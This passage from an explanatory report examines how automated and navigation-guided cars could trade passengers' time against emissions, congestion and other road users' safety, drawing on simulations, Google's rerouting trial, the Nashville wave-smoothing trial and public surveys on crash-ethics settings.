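They also estimated that if eco-driving cars made up an average of 20% of traffic from 2024 to 2050, eco-driving alone would cut San Francisco's emissions over that period by about 7%. Combined with the expected growth in electric and hybrid cars, the cut would be about 17%. Both figures are relative to a fleet with only combustion engines. Eco-driving also reduces emissions from electric cars, because they use less electricity when they stop less often, and power stations still emit carbon. This part of the benefit will shrink as electricity gets cleaner.

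### A small weight on other people's time

Simulated savings from better routes are older and more modest. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, used mobile phone records to estimate morning traffic in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. They then gave every driver the same degree of concern for others, λ, so that each road's cost became:

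own travel time + λ × delay caused to other drivers

At λ = 0 everyone is selfish, and at λ = 1 traffic reaches the social optimum. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the time drivers lost to congestion by 16 to 28%, saving the average commuter 1.1 to 2.6 minutes. In Rio, the average trip fell from 34.7 minutes to 32.1.

Small weights were enough to achieve much of this benefit. In a small example network, a λ of 0.1 achieved almost 40% of the possible saving and a λ of 0.2 achieved 60%. The five cities also got a substantial part of their savings from modest weights. More drivers gained than lost, and small weights made individual gains and losses smaller. This suggests that designers could set a low weight without asking anyone for a large sacrifice.

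However, Çolak and colleagues gave the same weight to everybody, whereas for many years only some cars will be automated. They also point out that most drivers would not notice the saving, because it is smaller than the usual variation from weather and traffic lights. The saving may still be worthwhile for the city, but passengers have little reason to ask for it.

### When everyone follows the same advice

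Millions of drivers already follow routes from software that usually looks for the best route for each driver separately. In a simulation of Salt Lake City, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) found that drivers who followed the app cut their travel time by 6.5% and their emissions by 1.7%. The simulation used the light traffic of the Covid-19 pandemic, and the researchers expected larger effects on busier roads.

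In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from GPS records and requested routes from six services run by Google, Bing, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and repeated each simulation ten times with different drivers.

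When everyone followed a navigation service, the number of road segments with at least one car fell by 12 to 14% in Florence, 4 to 7% in Milan and 10 to 14% in Rome, depending on the service. In heavy traffic, emissions fell at first as more drivers followed the advice, but the benefit later levelled off or shrank, and in Rome it sometimes reversed. Bing Maps cut emissions most there when 20% of drivers used it. At high levels of use, it raised them by up to 9.1% compared with no service, and Google Maps raised them by up to 2.2%. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22% when everybody used them.

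Cornacchia and colleagues reproduced the levelling-off on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all the cars travelled between the same two points, emissions kept falling as more cars took the fastest route. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle and the benefit levelled off. This suggests that the problem comes from many fast routes passing through the same junctions, so it could arise in cities with very different street plans.

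TomTom's eco-routing option, which weighs fuel against time, followed the same general pattern but performed better than most of the services. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 70% of drivers used it. A carbon term in each car's objective function therefore does not guarantee low emissions for the city, because a route that is clean for one car may not be clean once thousands of cars take it.

The routes in these simulations were based on typical traffic conditions and did not change when a queue formed, so the simulations cannot show whether live rerouting would ease crowding or worsen it. A live service would detect the queue and send some later drivers another way, which might reduce the crowding. Cornacchia and colleagues instead expect the constant feedback between drivers and software to make it worse.

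Automated cars could make either outcome more likely. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services optimise each trip separately, partly because they cannot make drivers follow directions. A robotaxi company controls its cars, so it could spread them across several good routes. If it instead gives each car the fastest route for its own trip, the whole fleet will behave like drivers who always follow the app.

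The simulations also complicate the choice between the school street and the main road. As more drivers followed a service's directions, traffic moved towards motorways and main roads. These roads make up about 6% of the network, but their share of emissions rose from 18 to 36% in Florence and from 10 to 26% in Milan. This shift helps children on quiet streets but harms people who live beside the main roads, who may already have the noisiest and most polluted homes. A designer who tells every car to avoid the school needs to consider these residents too.

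### Putting a number on each person's danger

Emissions are fairly easy to add up, because a kilogram of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever car emits it. Danger affects particular people, so a planner that accounts for it has to estimate the risk to each of them.

Geisslinger and colleagues predict where each person nearby is likely to be over the next few seconds, as a spread of probabilities around the most likely path. For every path the car might take, the planner multiplies each person's chance of being in a collision by the harm the collision would do them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

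The harm depends partly on how suddenly a collision changes a person's speed:

change in speed = other party's mass / combined mass × closing speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a closing speed of 36 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The researchers used American crash records to estimate the probability of serious injury from such changes in speed, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. They deliberately left out age and sex, which influenced GPT-4's answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

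### Three rules, three different paths

Once the planner has a risk for each person, it needs a rule for comparing one set of risks with another. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several such rules. Under the Bayes principle, the best path is the one with the lowest average risk, which for a fixed group of people is also the lowest total. Under the equality principle, it is the one with the smallest differences between people's risks, for reasons of fairness like Berkey's. Under the maximin principle, it is the one whose worst possible injury is least severe, however unlikely that injury is. Contissa and colleagues' Rawlsian car instead compared people's chances of dying.

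These rules can lead to different choices even in ordinary driving. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a narrow one-way street with a stone wall on the other side. It can pass close to the cyclist at normal speed, pass wide at normal speed and risk scraping the wall, or pass close but slowly. Passing slowly makes any injury milder but doubles the time the car spends beside the cyclist, and therefore the chance of contact. Touching the bicycle would not hurt the passenger. The figures below are illustrative, and collision chances are per 100,000 passes.

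| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average risk | Difference | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, normal speed | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Wide, normal speed | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Close, slow | 20 × 0.35 = 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.35 |

Under the Bayes principle, which minimises total risk, the car passes the cyclist closely at normal speed. Under equality it passes wide, and under maximin it passes closely but slowly. A selfish car would make the same choice as the Bayes car, because the two close passes are equally safe for its passengers and that one is faster, so counting everyone's risk does not always protect the cyclist.

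Each rule also has a weakness. Under the equality principle alone, a car would expose both people to a risk of 7 rather than leave the cyclist at 6 and the passenger at zero. Under maximin alone, it would accept a thousand bruises to avoid a tiny chance of a broken leg. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight and add up the results. But maximin uses the full harm, such as 0.6, which would overwhelm risks as small as 0.00006, so they raise the harm to a power. In the example, a power of 19 reduces 0.6 to about 0.00006, but it reduces 0.9 only to 0.135, which would still overwhelm everything else. The choice of power can therefore decide who bears the danger.

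The car's fourth option is to wait behind the cyclist until the road widens. If waiting carries almost no risk, it is the best choice under all three rules, and the only argument against it is that it delays the passenger. In everyday driving, how much weight the car gives to trip time may therefore matter more than which theory of fairness it follows.

Geisslinger and colleagues add a principle of responsibility, which reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person helped to create it, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The weight never falls to zero. One purpose is to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars and counting on them to stop. Applied mechanically, the principle would also give less weight to the risk to a child who runs into the road outside a school, so designers would need an exception for children. The researchers leave the size of the reduction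 to later work.

Other engineers have adopted the approach. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares an "ethical" mode of a learning system, which uses the Bayes, equality and maximin principles, with a "selfish" mode that counts only the risk to the car itself.

### Seeing the car from outside

Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose planner can switch between egoistic, altruistic and collective settings, think Geisslinger and colleagues' method is incomplete because it estimates every risk using only the car's information. When a car overtakes a lorry, it may have exact information about its own path while the lorry driver cannot see it. The manoeuvre is then more dangerous when judged from what the lorry driver knows than from the car's information.

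Their planner therefore estimates how well other drivers can predict the car's movements. In one simulated merge, even under the collective setting, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well. When they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind them.

The collective setting made other road users much safer for a small increase in the car's own risk, and it reduced the car's progress only slightly. At the T-junctions, the car covered about 1% less distance in the same time under the collective setting than under the egoistic one, and 2 to 11% less under the altruistic one. At the merges, the car sometimes got further under the collective setting than under the egoistic one.

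Of the 683 scenarios, 547 used the same T-junction with different traffic, and the rest were merges and stretches of an American motorway, so the results may not hold on a street full of pedestrians. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. A real car that misjudged what a lorry driver could see might take the narrow gap when it should have waited.

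### Assumed drivers and extra trips

The simulated human drivers in both eco-driving studies follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them speed up towards a preferred speed and brake when the gap ahead becomes too small. The formula has no term for impatience. Real drivers may tailgate a car that slows down long before a red light, or cut in front of it, which would waste fuel and could cause a crash. In Jayawardana and colleagues' simulations, eco-driving was as safe as human driving on measures such as the time left before a collision, but the researchers accept that people may react in unexpected ways. They also assumed that pedestrians and cyclists obey the rules and that traffic lights run on fixed timings. Lights that respond to traffic would make the next green harder to predict.

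The worse simulated drivers are at choosing routes on their own, the more a navigation service appears to help. To simulate drivers without a service, Cornacchia and colleagues multiplied the travel time of each road by a random number between 1 and 5, then had each driver take the route that looked fastest. The findings stayed much the same with an upper limit of 3 or 7. But many real drivers share the same habits, such as staying on a familiar main road, rather than making random mistakes, so traffic without the services may already be more concentrated than the simulation assumes.

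Researchers also choose the adoption rate themselves. Cornacchia and colleagues randomly picked which drivers across the whole city used a service. Automated cars will probably cluster where robotaxi companies operate or where people can afford to buy them, so half the traffic in one district might be automated and almost none in another. A citywide average of 10% could then produce quite different results from 10% on every street.

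The largest uncertainty over emissions may be how much people travel. Easier trips could encourage more of them, especially if passengers can work or sleep on the way, and robotaxis also drive empty between customers. If eco-driving cuts emissions per kilometre by 11%, about 12% more driving would cancel the saving. With a 22% cut, it would take 28% more driving. At 10% adoption, the 11% saving could shrink to a quarter of its size, or less than 3%, and a similar percentage increase in traffic would cancel it. Software that controls how a car approaches a traffic light can't prevent this extra driving, but a government could, for instance by charging for each kilometre driven.

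## Trials on public roads

Two large American trials tested similar ideas in ordinary traffic. Google changed the routes its navigation app recommended in ten cities, and a group of universities and carmakers drove 100 cars with modified cruise control on a busy highway near Nashville. Every car had a human at the wheel, so neither trial tested an automated driving system. But both trials involved real drivers, who can ignore advice, switch software off or cut in front of a car that leaves room for others, which simulated drivers seldom do.

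### Google's ten-city routing trial

A navigation app scores each stretch of road, mainly by driving time, and recommends the route with the lowest total. Google's researchers chose about 100 often-congested segments in each city and added a penalty to their scores. Suppose the usual route takes 20 minutes and includes one of these segments, while another route takes 20.5 minutes. With a one-minute penalty on the segment, the usual route scores 21, so the app recommends the other one. It would still recommend the usual route over one that took 25 minutes.

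The figures in that example are illustrative, but the size of the penalty always limits how much time a driver can lose. The penalty works like a small toll, except that nobody pays it. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) explain in *The power of collaboration* that the modified app preferred alternatives with similar travel times and road types.

The trial, published in the journal Nature Cities in June 2026, lasted six months. Each city alternated between treatment days, when the penalties applied to every trip that would have used a targeted segment, and control days, when the app worked as usual.

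The trial alternated days with and without rerouting because rerouting random trips and comparing them with others on the same day would have been misleading. Suppose a congested road and its alternative both take 20 minutes. The app moves a few drivers to the alternative, and the congested road now takes 19.6 minutes. The rerouted drivers' trips are 0.4 minutes longer than everyone else's, so rerouting looks harmful, even though they have lost no time and the others have saved some. Only a comparison with a day when nobody was rerouted shows this. Alternating the days also spread the effects of weather, roadworks and school holidays over both conditions.

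Google changed its recommendation for under 2% of the trips it observed. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption there fell by an estimated 0.5 to 1.0%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the extra traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. This wider result is more important, because a road will usually speed up when cars are taken off it, but it was less certain than the estimate for the targeted segments.

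Higher speeds do not always mean shorter trips. A driver who swaps 10 km at 30 km/h for 11 km at 33 km/h goes 10% faster but still takes 20 minutes, and may burn more fuel. Travel times are therefore a better measure. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that travel times fell by 0.7%, which is about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. The largest gains came in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds on them rose by about 4.6%.

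The two accounts of the climate benefit differ. Arora and Kreidieh write that the software change could save thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate reported about 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit. At $200 a tonne, the value used earlier for the school street, 1,000 tonnes would be worth $200,000 a year. That is very little for a large city, although the software change was also small.

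### Who lost time and who got the traffic

Arora and Kreidieh give no figure for the time that rerouted drivers lost. If 2% of drivers each lost a minute, the other 98% would have to save only about 1.2 seconds each to make up for it, which the trial could easily have achieved. But a commuter whose usual road is on the list could lose a minute every treatment day without this showing in the average.

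In Atlanta, the penalties spread traffic from the central highway across more roads, mostly around the edge of the city. Each of these roads gained less traffic than the highway lost, and Arora and Kreidieh report that they kept higher average speeds even with the added vehicles. This helps drivers, but not people who live beside those roads or have to cross them. Choosing alternative roads of a similar type should have limited the harm by keeping most highway trips off small residential streets.

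In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent its traffic down a single-track country road. According to Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, some residents of three villages could not get out of their homes. The error had nothing to do with the trial, but it shows why the type of road matters. A scheme that deliberately rerouted cars without considering the capacity of small roads could do similar damage.

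### Whether drivers agreed

Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the rerouted drivers or the city authorities. In his headline, *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, Smith (2026) assumed that the drivers had not agreed. Google's silence makes the complaint understandable but does not establish that they hadn't.

The trial placed little burden on drivers. The alternative routes took about as long as the usual ones, and the app only recommended them, so anyone who knew a better way could take it. Companies also adjust their routing software often, and few people would want to approve every adjustment.

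However, people follow a navigation app because they think it gives them the route that is best for them. A financial adviser who recommended a slightly worse fund to help steady the market would abuse a client's trust, even if the client lost only a few dollars. The small delay is a good reason not to require a signed form from every driver, but it does not justify hiding the change of purpose. Google could easily have given a general notice that some routes take account of citywide traffic, with a setting to turn this off.

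Such a notice might have weakened the measured effect, because some drivers would have opted out. But a city that wants to run a scheme openly needs to know how many drivers would opt out. If most drivers in the trial did not know about it, the results may overstate what an open scheme could achieve.

Paying drivers to take a detour is another way to obtain their agreement, since accepting the reward is clear consent. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) describes an algorithm that offers individual drivers rewards for taking different routes, and reports congestion reductions of up to 11% in its experiments.

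A notice or a payment would still leave residents of the roads that receive the traffic without a say, which is a reason to involve the city. Openness is even more important in a robotaxi, because a passenger cannot overrule the route as a driver can.

### How one car can calm a traffic wave

Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the Google study, also helped lead the Nashville trial. CIRCLES, the consortium that organised it, wanted to reduce the stop-and-go waves that form in dense traffic. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back along the queue. Drivers far behind then stop for no visible reason and burn extra fuel when they speed up again.

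A car can absorb a wave by leaving a larger gap ahead and letting the gap shrink and grow. Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 20 km/h and ten seconds at 40 km/h. A car following at a steady 30 km/h gets about 28 metres closer during each slow spell and falls back by the same distance during each fast one. The cars behind it can then drive at a steady 30 km/h too.

The smoothing car covers the same distance as the car ahead, so its passengers lose almost no time. They also get a more comfortable ride. The main drawback is that other drivers move into the gap, and each one may delay the car by about two seconds, the usual spacing between vehicles. Longer waves make this more likely, because spells of 30 seconds instead of ten would need a spare gap of about 83 metres.

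Researchers had already tested the idea on a circular track 260 metres long, with one automated car among 21 driven by humans. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the automated car cut the group's fuel consumption by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. The effect on traffic flow was less consistent, ranging from a fall of 2.5% to a rise of 14.1% across the three tests described in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017). The track had only one lane, so no driver could cut in front of another.

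### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24, which has four lanes towards Nashville and carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The organisers hired over 150 people, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, and trained them to drive the cars, mostly Nissan Rogues, in assigned lanes using the modified cruise control. Along about four miles of the route, 276 cameras on tall poles tracked every vehicle, so the researchers could observe the surrounding traffic as well as their own fleet.

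*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central computer used live traffic data to calculate target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. In 97 of the cars, a small onboard computer then changed the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control. In the Nissans, it did this by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The three gap settings were about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, or 20, 25 and 33 metres at 60 km/h.

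The researchers trained this software by trial and error in simulation. Its reward was:

reward = 1 − *c*₁ × acceleration² − *c*₂ × (speed − target speed)² − *c*₃ × average fuel use − *c*₄ × gap penalty

The gap penalty is 1 if the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The fuel term averages over several vehicles, so the formula includes a social goal. The driver's trip time counts only through the target speed. For safety and social acceptability, Lee and colleagues also prevented the software from setting a speed more than 15 miles an hour below the car's very recent average. They let it set speeds up to 73 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 70.

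### What the cameras recorded

The clearest result comes from one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 with a different controller that set its acceleration directly. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes its passage through a single wave. The variance of speeds, a measure of how much they fluctuate, was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car than among those up to 1,400 metres ahead.

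Variance squares deviations from the average speed, which makes the change look larger than it would feel to a driver. The typical deviation fell 31%, from about 16 km/h to 11 km/h. On the circular track, the same measure fell 49.5% to 80.8%.

The calming effect faded with distance. Variance was 52% lower across all the vehicles up to 600 metres behind the car, 22% lower up to 1,000 metres and 5% higher up to 1,400 metres. If cars in dense traffic are 25 metres apart, 600 metres of one lane holds about 24, so smoothing a whole lane might require one equipped car in 24, or about 4%. Hayat and colleagues expected the trial's cars to make up only 1 to 3% of traffic.

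A wave can also weaken by itself, so comparing the traffic ahead of the test car with the traffic behind it does not prove that the car calmed the wave. Hayat and colleagues checked another lane with no test car, where the wave continued through the whole stretch. That supports their explanation, but the evidence comes from one wave on one morning. They measured speeds and did not report any fuel saving.

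Lee and colleagues mapped fuel consumption for the whole fleet on two days, estimating it from each vehicle's movements. The cars did not remove all the waves, and the researchers had not expected so few cars to do so. They say the cars may have improved energy efficiency somewhat, but they do not estimate by how much.

They do point to some suggestive episodes. On 16 November, a wave weakened when two cars with active controllers met it, grew while four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weakened again when several cars with active controllers arrived. Later that morning, a patch of very high fuel consumption appeared where all the controllers were off. The next day, the controllers were on for much more of the time, and no similarly large patch appeared.

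These episodes are weak evidence because bad traffic could turn the controllers off. On the Toyota, the controller could disengage after a close cut-in or when the vehicle ahead braked very hard, and it could not start again until the car reached 20 miles an hour. High fuel consumption and inactive controllers would then occur together even if the controllers had no effect on fuel use. Alternating days with the system on and off, as Google did, would have better shown whether the controllers saved fuel, but CIRCLES would have needed its 100 cars and hired drivers for much longer.

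### How drivers reacted

Cars in the trial had their controllers on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% the next day. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and traffic information arriving more reliably. These drivers had been hired and trained to use the system. Car owners might be less patient with a cruise control that leaves a gap that other cars can fill.

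Other motorists did move into the gaps. Lee and colleagues developed software to prevent unnecessary braking when this happened. In one example, a vehicle cut in 65 metres ahead, which posed no danger, but the main controller would still have braked sharply. The software softened its response for 2.9 seconds. Without it, a car meant to calm traffic could start a new wave of braking whenever somebody changed lanes.

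The Toyota's controller also had difficulty when its sensor stopped detecting the vehicle ahead, for instance on a bend. It could then underestimate the speed of traffic, drive too slowly and open a gap too large for the sensor to detect the vehicle again. To avoid this, Hayat and colleagues made the controller gradually assume a larger gap and speed up until the sensor detected the vehicle. The cameras recorded how surrounding motorists drove, but not whether they resented following a car that left so much room.

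### Why the measured gains are smaller

| Method | Simulation or test track | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 16 to 28% less time lost to congestion | 0.7% shorter travel times |
| Smoothing waves | 43% less fuel used | 31% smaller speed fluctuations behind one car in one wave, no overall fuel figure |

The two rerouting figures measure different things. The first, from a simulation by Çolak and colleagues, covers only the delay from congestion. In their simulation, the average trip in Rio became about 7.5% shorter, roughly ten times Google's improvement. But they changed how every driver chose a route, while Google rerouted under 2% of trips. They also let individual drivers lose more time. Physics Today's *Centralized routing scheme could relieve traffic congestion* (2016) describes the alternative routes in their study as adding perhaps a few minutes to a driver's trip.

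Google's scheme did well considering how few trips it changed. This agrees with Çolak and colleagues' finding that moderate concern for others achieves much of the possible saving. The result can also be reconciled with the models in which the first altruistic cars achieve nothing because selfish drivers take the space they leave, since those models describe traffic after drivers have adjusted. In Google's trial, few people had reason to change their habits, because a driver who found the highway clear on a treatment day could not count on it the next day.

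A permanent scheme might achieve less. Bayen told SFGate that "you cannot be too successful", because more people will then start driving, and said the researchers had made only marginal changes for this reason. Small improvements may attract fewer new trips, but six months of alternating days could not show whether they attract any.

Conditions on the track favoured smoothing more than those on the highway. The automated car on the track was one of 22, or 4.5% of traffic, and every other car on the circle was behind it. On the highway, if the test cars made up 2% of traffic and used their controllers 38% of the time, cars with active controllers were about 0.8% of traffic. The CIRCLES researchers also trained their software in a single-lane simulation, without lane changes, that used the same Intelligent Driver Model as the eco-driving studies.

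### A trial nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published trial seems to have tested an automated fleet that delays its passengers for a wider benefit. Google's trial of rerouting drivers came closest, but the drivers could ignore the advice. The drivers in Nashville were doing a paid job and stood to lose little time.

A robotaxi company could run such a trial by borrowing from both. Its cars could take considerate routes on alternate days across a whole district, and roadside cameras could record what happened to other traffic. The company would tell passengers beforehand, offer them a discount, and publish how much time they lost and how many refused. It would also have to count vehicles on the streets where traffic was diverted, including any streets that pass a school. In most cities its fleet would be a small share of traffic, so the trial might need many months to detect an effect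 as small as Google's.

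## Surveys and experiments: what people approve and what they would ride in

A robotaxi company could run a trial to learn how many passengers refuse a slower ride that benefits other people. For now, most of the evidence about what passengers would accept comes from surveys and laboratory games. Researchers have usually asked about unavoidable crashes, and much less often about speed, routes or emissions.

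### Approving of a car and buying it

Much of this research builds on *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. The researchers ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 people in the United States, each paid 25 cents. Most of the questions concerned a car that could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The scores below are medians out of 100, except where the table gives a percentage.

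| People | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Sacrificing one passenger to save ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral than killing the ten |
| 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved only one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | Buying a car that would sacrifice them and a relative | Likelihood of 19, against 50 for a car that protects its passengers |
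| 267 | Dividing 100 points among several types of car | The self-sacrificing car got 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as one to buy |
| 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 in every version |
| 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Likelihood of 21, against 59 without the law |

People admired cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, and wanted other people to own them, but were less willing to buy one themselves. This is Johanna's problem again, since each person has a reason to choose a car that puts its passengers first.

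A mandate is supposed to solve that problem, but these participants did not want one. Even when they imagined only themselves dying to save ten pedestrians, their average support for regulation was between 36 and 48 out of 100. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring impartial cars might cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would put off switching to a safer technology. They also warned that opinions on such a new issue could change.

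The fall from 59 to 21 is large, but its cause is uncertain. Participants gave these answers after imagining a car that killed them, sometimes with their child beside them. A real buyer would also think about price, comfort and the many ordinary crashes the car would prevent. Participants were also comparing a regulated car with an unregulated one, so some may have objected more to government interference than to the sacrifice.

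### A choice of settings in Britain and Japan

People who dislike having a rule imposed on them might accept driverless cars if they could choose the ethics setting themselves. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, with 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan. Participants imagined that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary cars and have the same features. They were told that such cars could prevent at least 90% of accidents, but would have to be programmed in advance to respond to any collisions.

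Participants first said how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. They then learned about three possible crash settings: save the most people, always save the car's occupants, or always save pedestrians.

| | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to buy, before learning about the three crash settings | 74% | 82% |
| Would choose to save the most people | 46% | 25% |
| Would choose to save pedestrians | 23% | 57% |
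| Would choose to save occupants | 23% | 16% |
| Would choose to save occupants if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40% |
| Would choose to save pedestrians if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74% |

The gap between what people wanted for all cars and what they would choose for their own was much smaller in Britain and Japan than in the American surveys. In Britain, 55% thought that all cars should save the most people, and 46% would choose that setting for their own. In Japan, 55% thought that all cars should save pedestrians, and 57% would choose that for their own. But answers shifted sharply towards whichever group included a relative. Most children both ride and walk, so a parent's choice of setting may depend on whether they picture their child as a passenger or a pedestrian.

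Takaguchi and colleagues also asked how likely people were to buy a car if the law gave every car the same setting. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British average fell from 5.1 to 4.1 if all cars saved the most people, 4.1 if they saved occupants and 3.6 if they saved pedestrians. The Japanese average fell from 5.7 to 4.2, 4.1 and 4.8, in the same order. The researchers therefore recommend offering some choice of setting.

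Their evidence for that recommendation is indirect, because they did not ask how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. About 77% of British and 79% of Japanese participants were likely to buy a car under at least one of the three mandates, which suggests that a choice would keep nearly all the original buyers. But someone who would buy an impartial car if every car had to be impartial might not want one if other buyers could choose to protect themselves. The researchers also asked the first question before describing and illustrating the three settings, so part of the fall may come from picturing such crashes.

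The researchers then offered pairs of cars with different settings at prices from £15,000 to £23,000. They estimated from these choices that the average British participant would need a discount of £10,700 to accept a car that saves pedestrians instead of one that saves the most people, while the average Japanese participant would pay £4,180 extra for the car that saves pedestrians. The British figure is especially rough because it exceeds £8,000, the largest possible price difference between two cars.

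Takaguchi and colleagues list 13 earlier studies of crash choices, but only two covered buying: the American work and a 2021 study by Liu and Liu. Liu and Liu found that 580 people in China had no moral preference between saving the most people and saving occupants, but would pay more for a car that saved its occupants.

### A rock on a Swedish road

Paid volunteers on websites may differ from the rest of the population. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports 12,815 decisions by a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden. In the scenario, a huge rock falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, it hits the rock and everyone inside dies. If it swerves, it kills the people on a pedestrian crossing in the other lane. Each participant saw ten versions, with one to five people in the car and one to five on the crossing.

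In the basic version, where everyone was an adult and nobody had done anything wrong, participants chose to sacrifice the passengers in 78% of decisions. The share fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% when they were children crossing properly.

Habla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate two things that such percentages mix together, how much each extra life counts and a fixed reluctance to kill any pedestrians at all. In the basic version of the model, an extra passenger counted about as much as an extra pedestrian. Because of the fixed reluctance, though, the average participant wanted the car to swerve and kill one pedestrian only if doing so would save about four passengers. If there were two pedestrians, four passengers were no longer enough. In effect, the average participant wanted the car to swerve only when its passengers outnumbered the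 pedestrians by at least three.

When swerving to save the passengers would harm one jaywalker, the average participant was undecided with two passengers in the car and preferred to swerve with more. When it would harm one child, the threshold was six passengers. These thresholds fit neither a rule of always saving the most people nor a rule of never harming a bystander. Only 20% of participants chose to save the larger group every time they could.

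The reluctance may be as much about swerving as about pedestrians. In the American surveys, the car had to swerve to kill its passenger, and only 23% of participants approved of this to save one pedestrian. In the Swedish survey, the car had to swerve to kill the pedestrians, and the average participant preferred to lose the passenger when the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian. A dislike of cars turning towards someone who would otherwise be safe would explain both results, but the American and Swedish surveys also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

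### Deciding before the journey

Choosing a self-driving car's settings means deciding in advance how to treat other people. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch tested whether deciding in advance changes how selfish people are. *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes their computerised experiments, in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma, a conflict between individual and group interests. Those who programmed an automated vehicle beforehand cooperated more than those who made the decisions directly.

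Gratch had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human representatives. The researchers' explanation is that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, a magazine report on the five experiments, adds that participants still cooperated more when they could reprogram the vehicle during the game. They also changed their programs in response to how the other players' vehicles behaved. If owners did the same, cars programmed to cooperate might encourage others to choose cooperative settings, but a few programmed selfishly could have the opposite effect.

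*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a related experiment in which group members contribute to a shared fund to avoid a common loss. Groups cooperated more, and avoided the loss more often, when software played on their behalf. The benefit was smaller when groups mixed humans and software, as a road with both human-driven and self-driving cars would. Participants also wrongly expected the software to contribute less than people.

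These results support asking passengers for their preferences at home, before they are late for a meeting. They do not show that people would sacrifice their lives for others. The Americans who rejected the self-sacrificing car were also deciding in advance, but about their own deaths. A game is probably a better guide to choices with small stakes, such as giving up ten seconds at a crossing. De Melo also pointed out that manufacturers and governments are likely to help program the cars, and the experiments are less informative about them.

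### When favouring passengers might save lives

An automated car could be much safer than a human driver even if it favoured its own passengers in a crash. If a rule requiring cars to be impartial puts buyers off, some will keep driving themselves, and more people may die. Feess and Muehlheusser (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyse this trade-off with a mathematical model in which a regulator decides how strongly automated cars should protect their passengers. In the model, impartial cars do the least harm once a crash is unavoidable, but stronger protection persuades more people to adopt the safer technology.

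Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year when humans drive every car. It would have 200 if every car were automated and impartial, and 240 if every car were automated and favoured its passengers. Suppose also that deaths fall in proportion to the share of drivers who switch. If half the drivers accept impartial cars, 600 people die each year. If 60% accept cars that favour their passengers, 544 die, which is 56 fewer than with impartial cars.

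In general, favouring passengers saves lives if:

*q* × (*H* − *F*) > *p* × (*H* − *I*)

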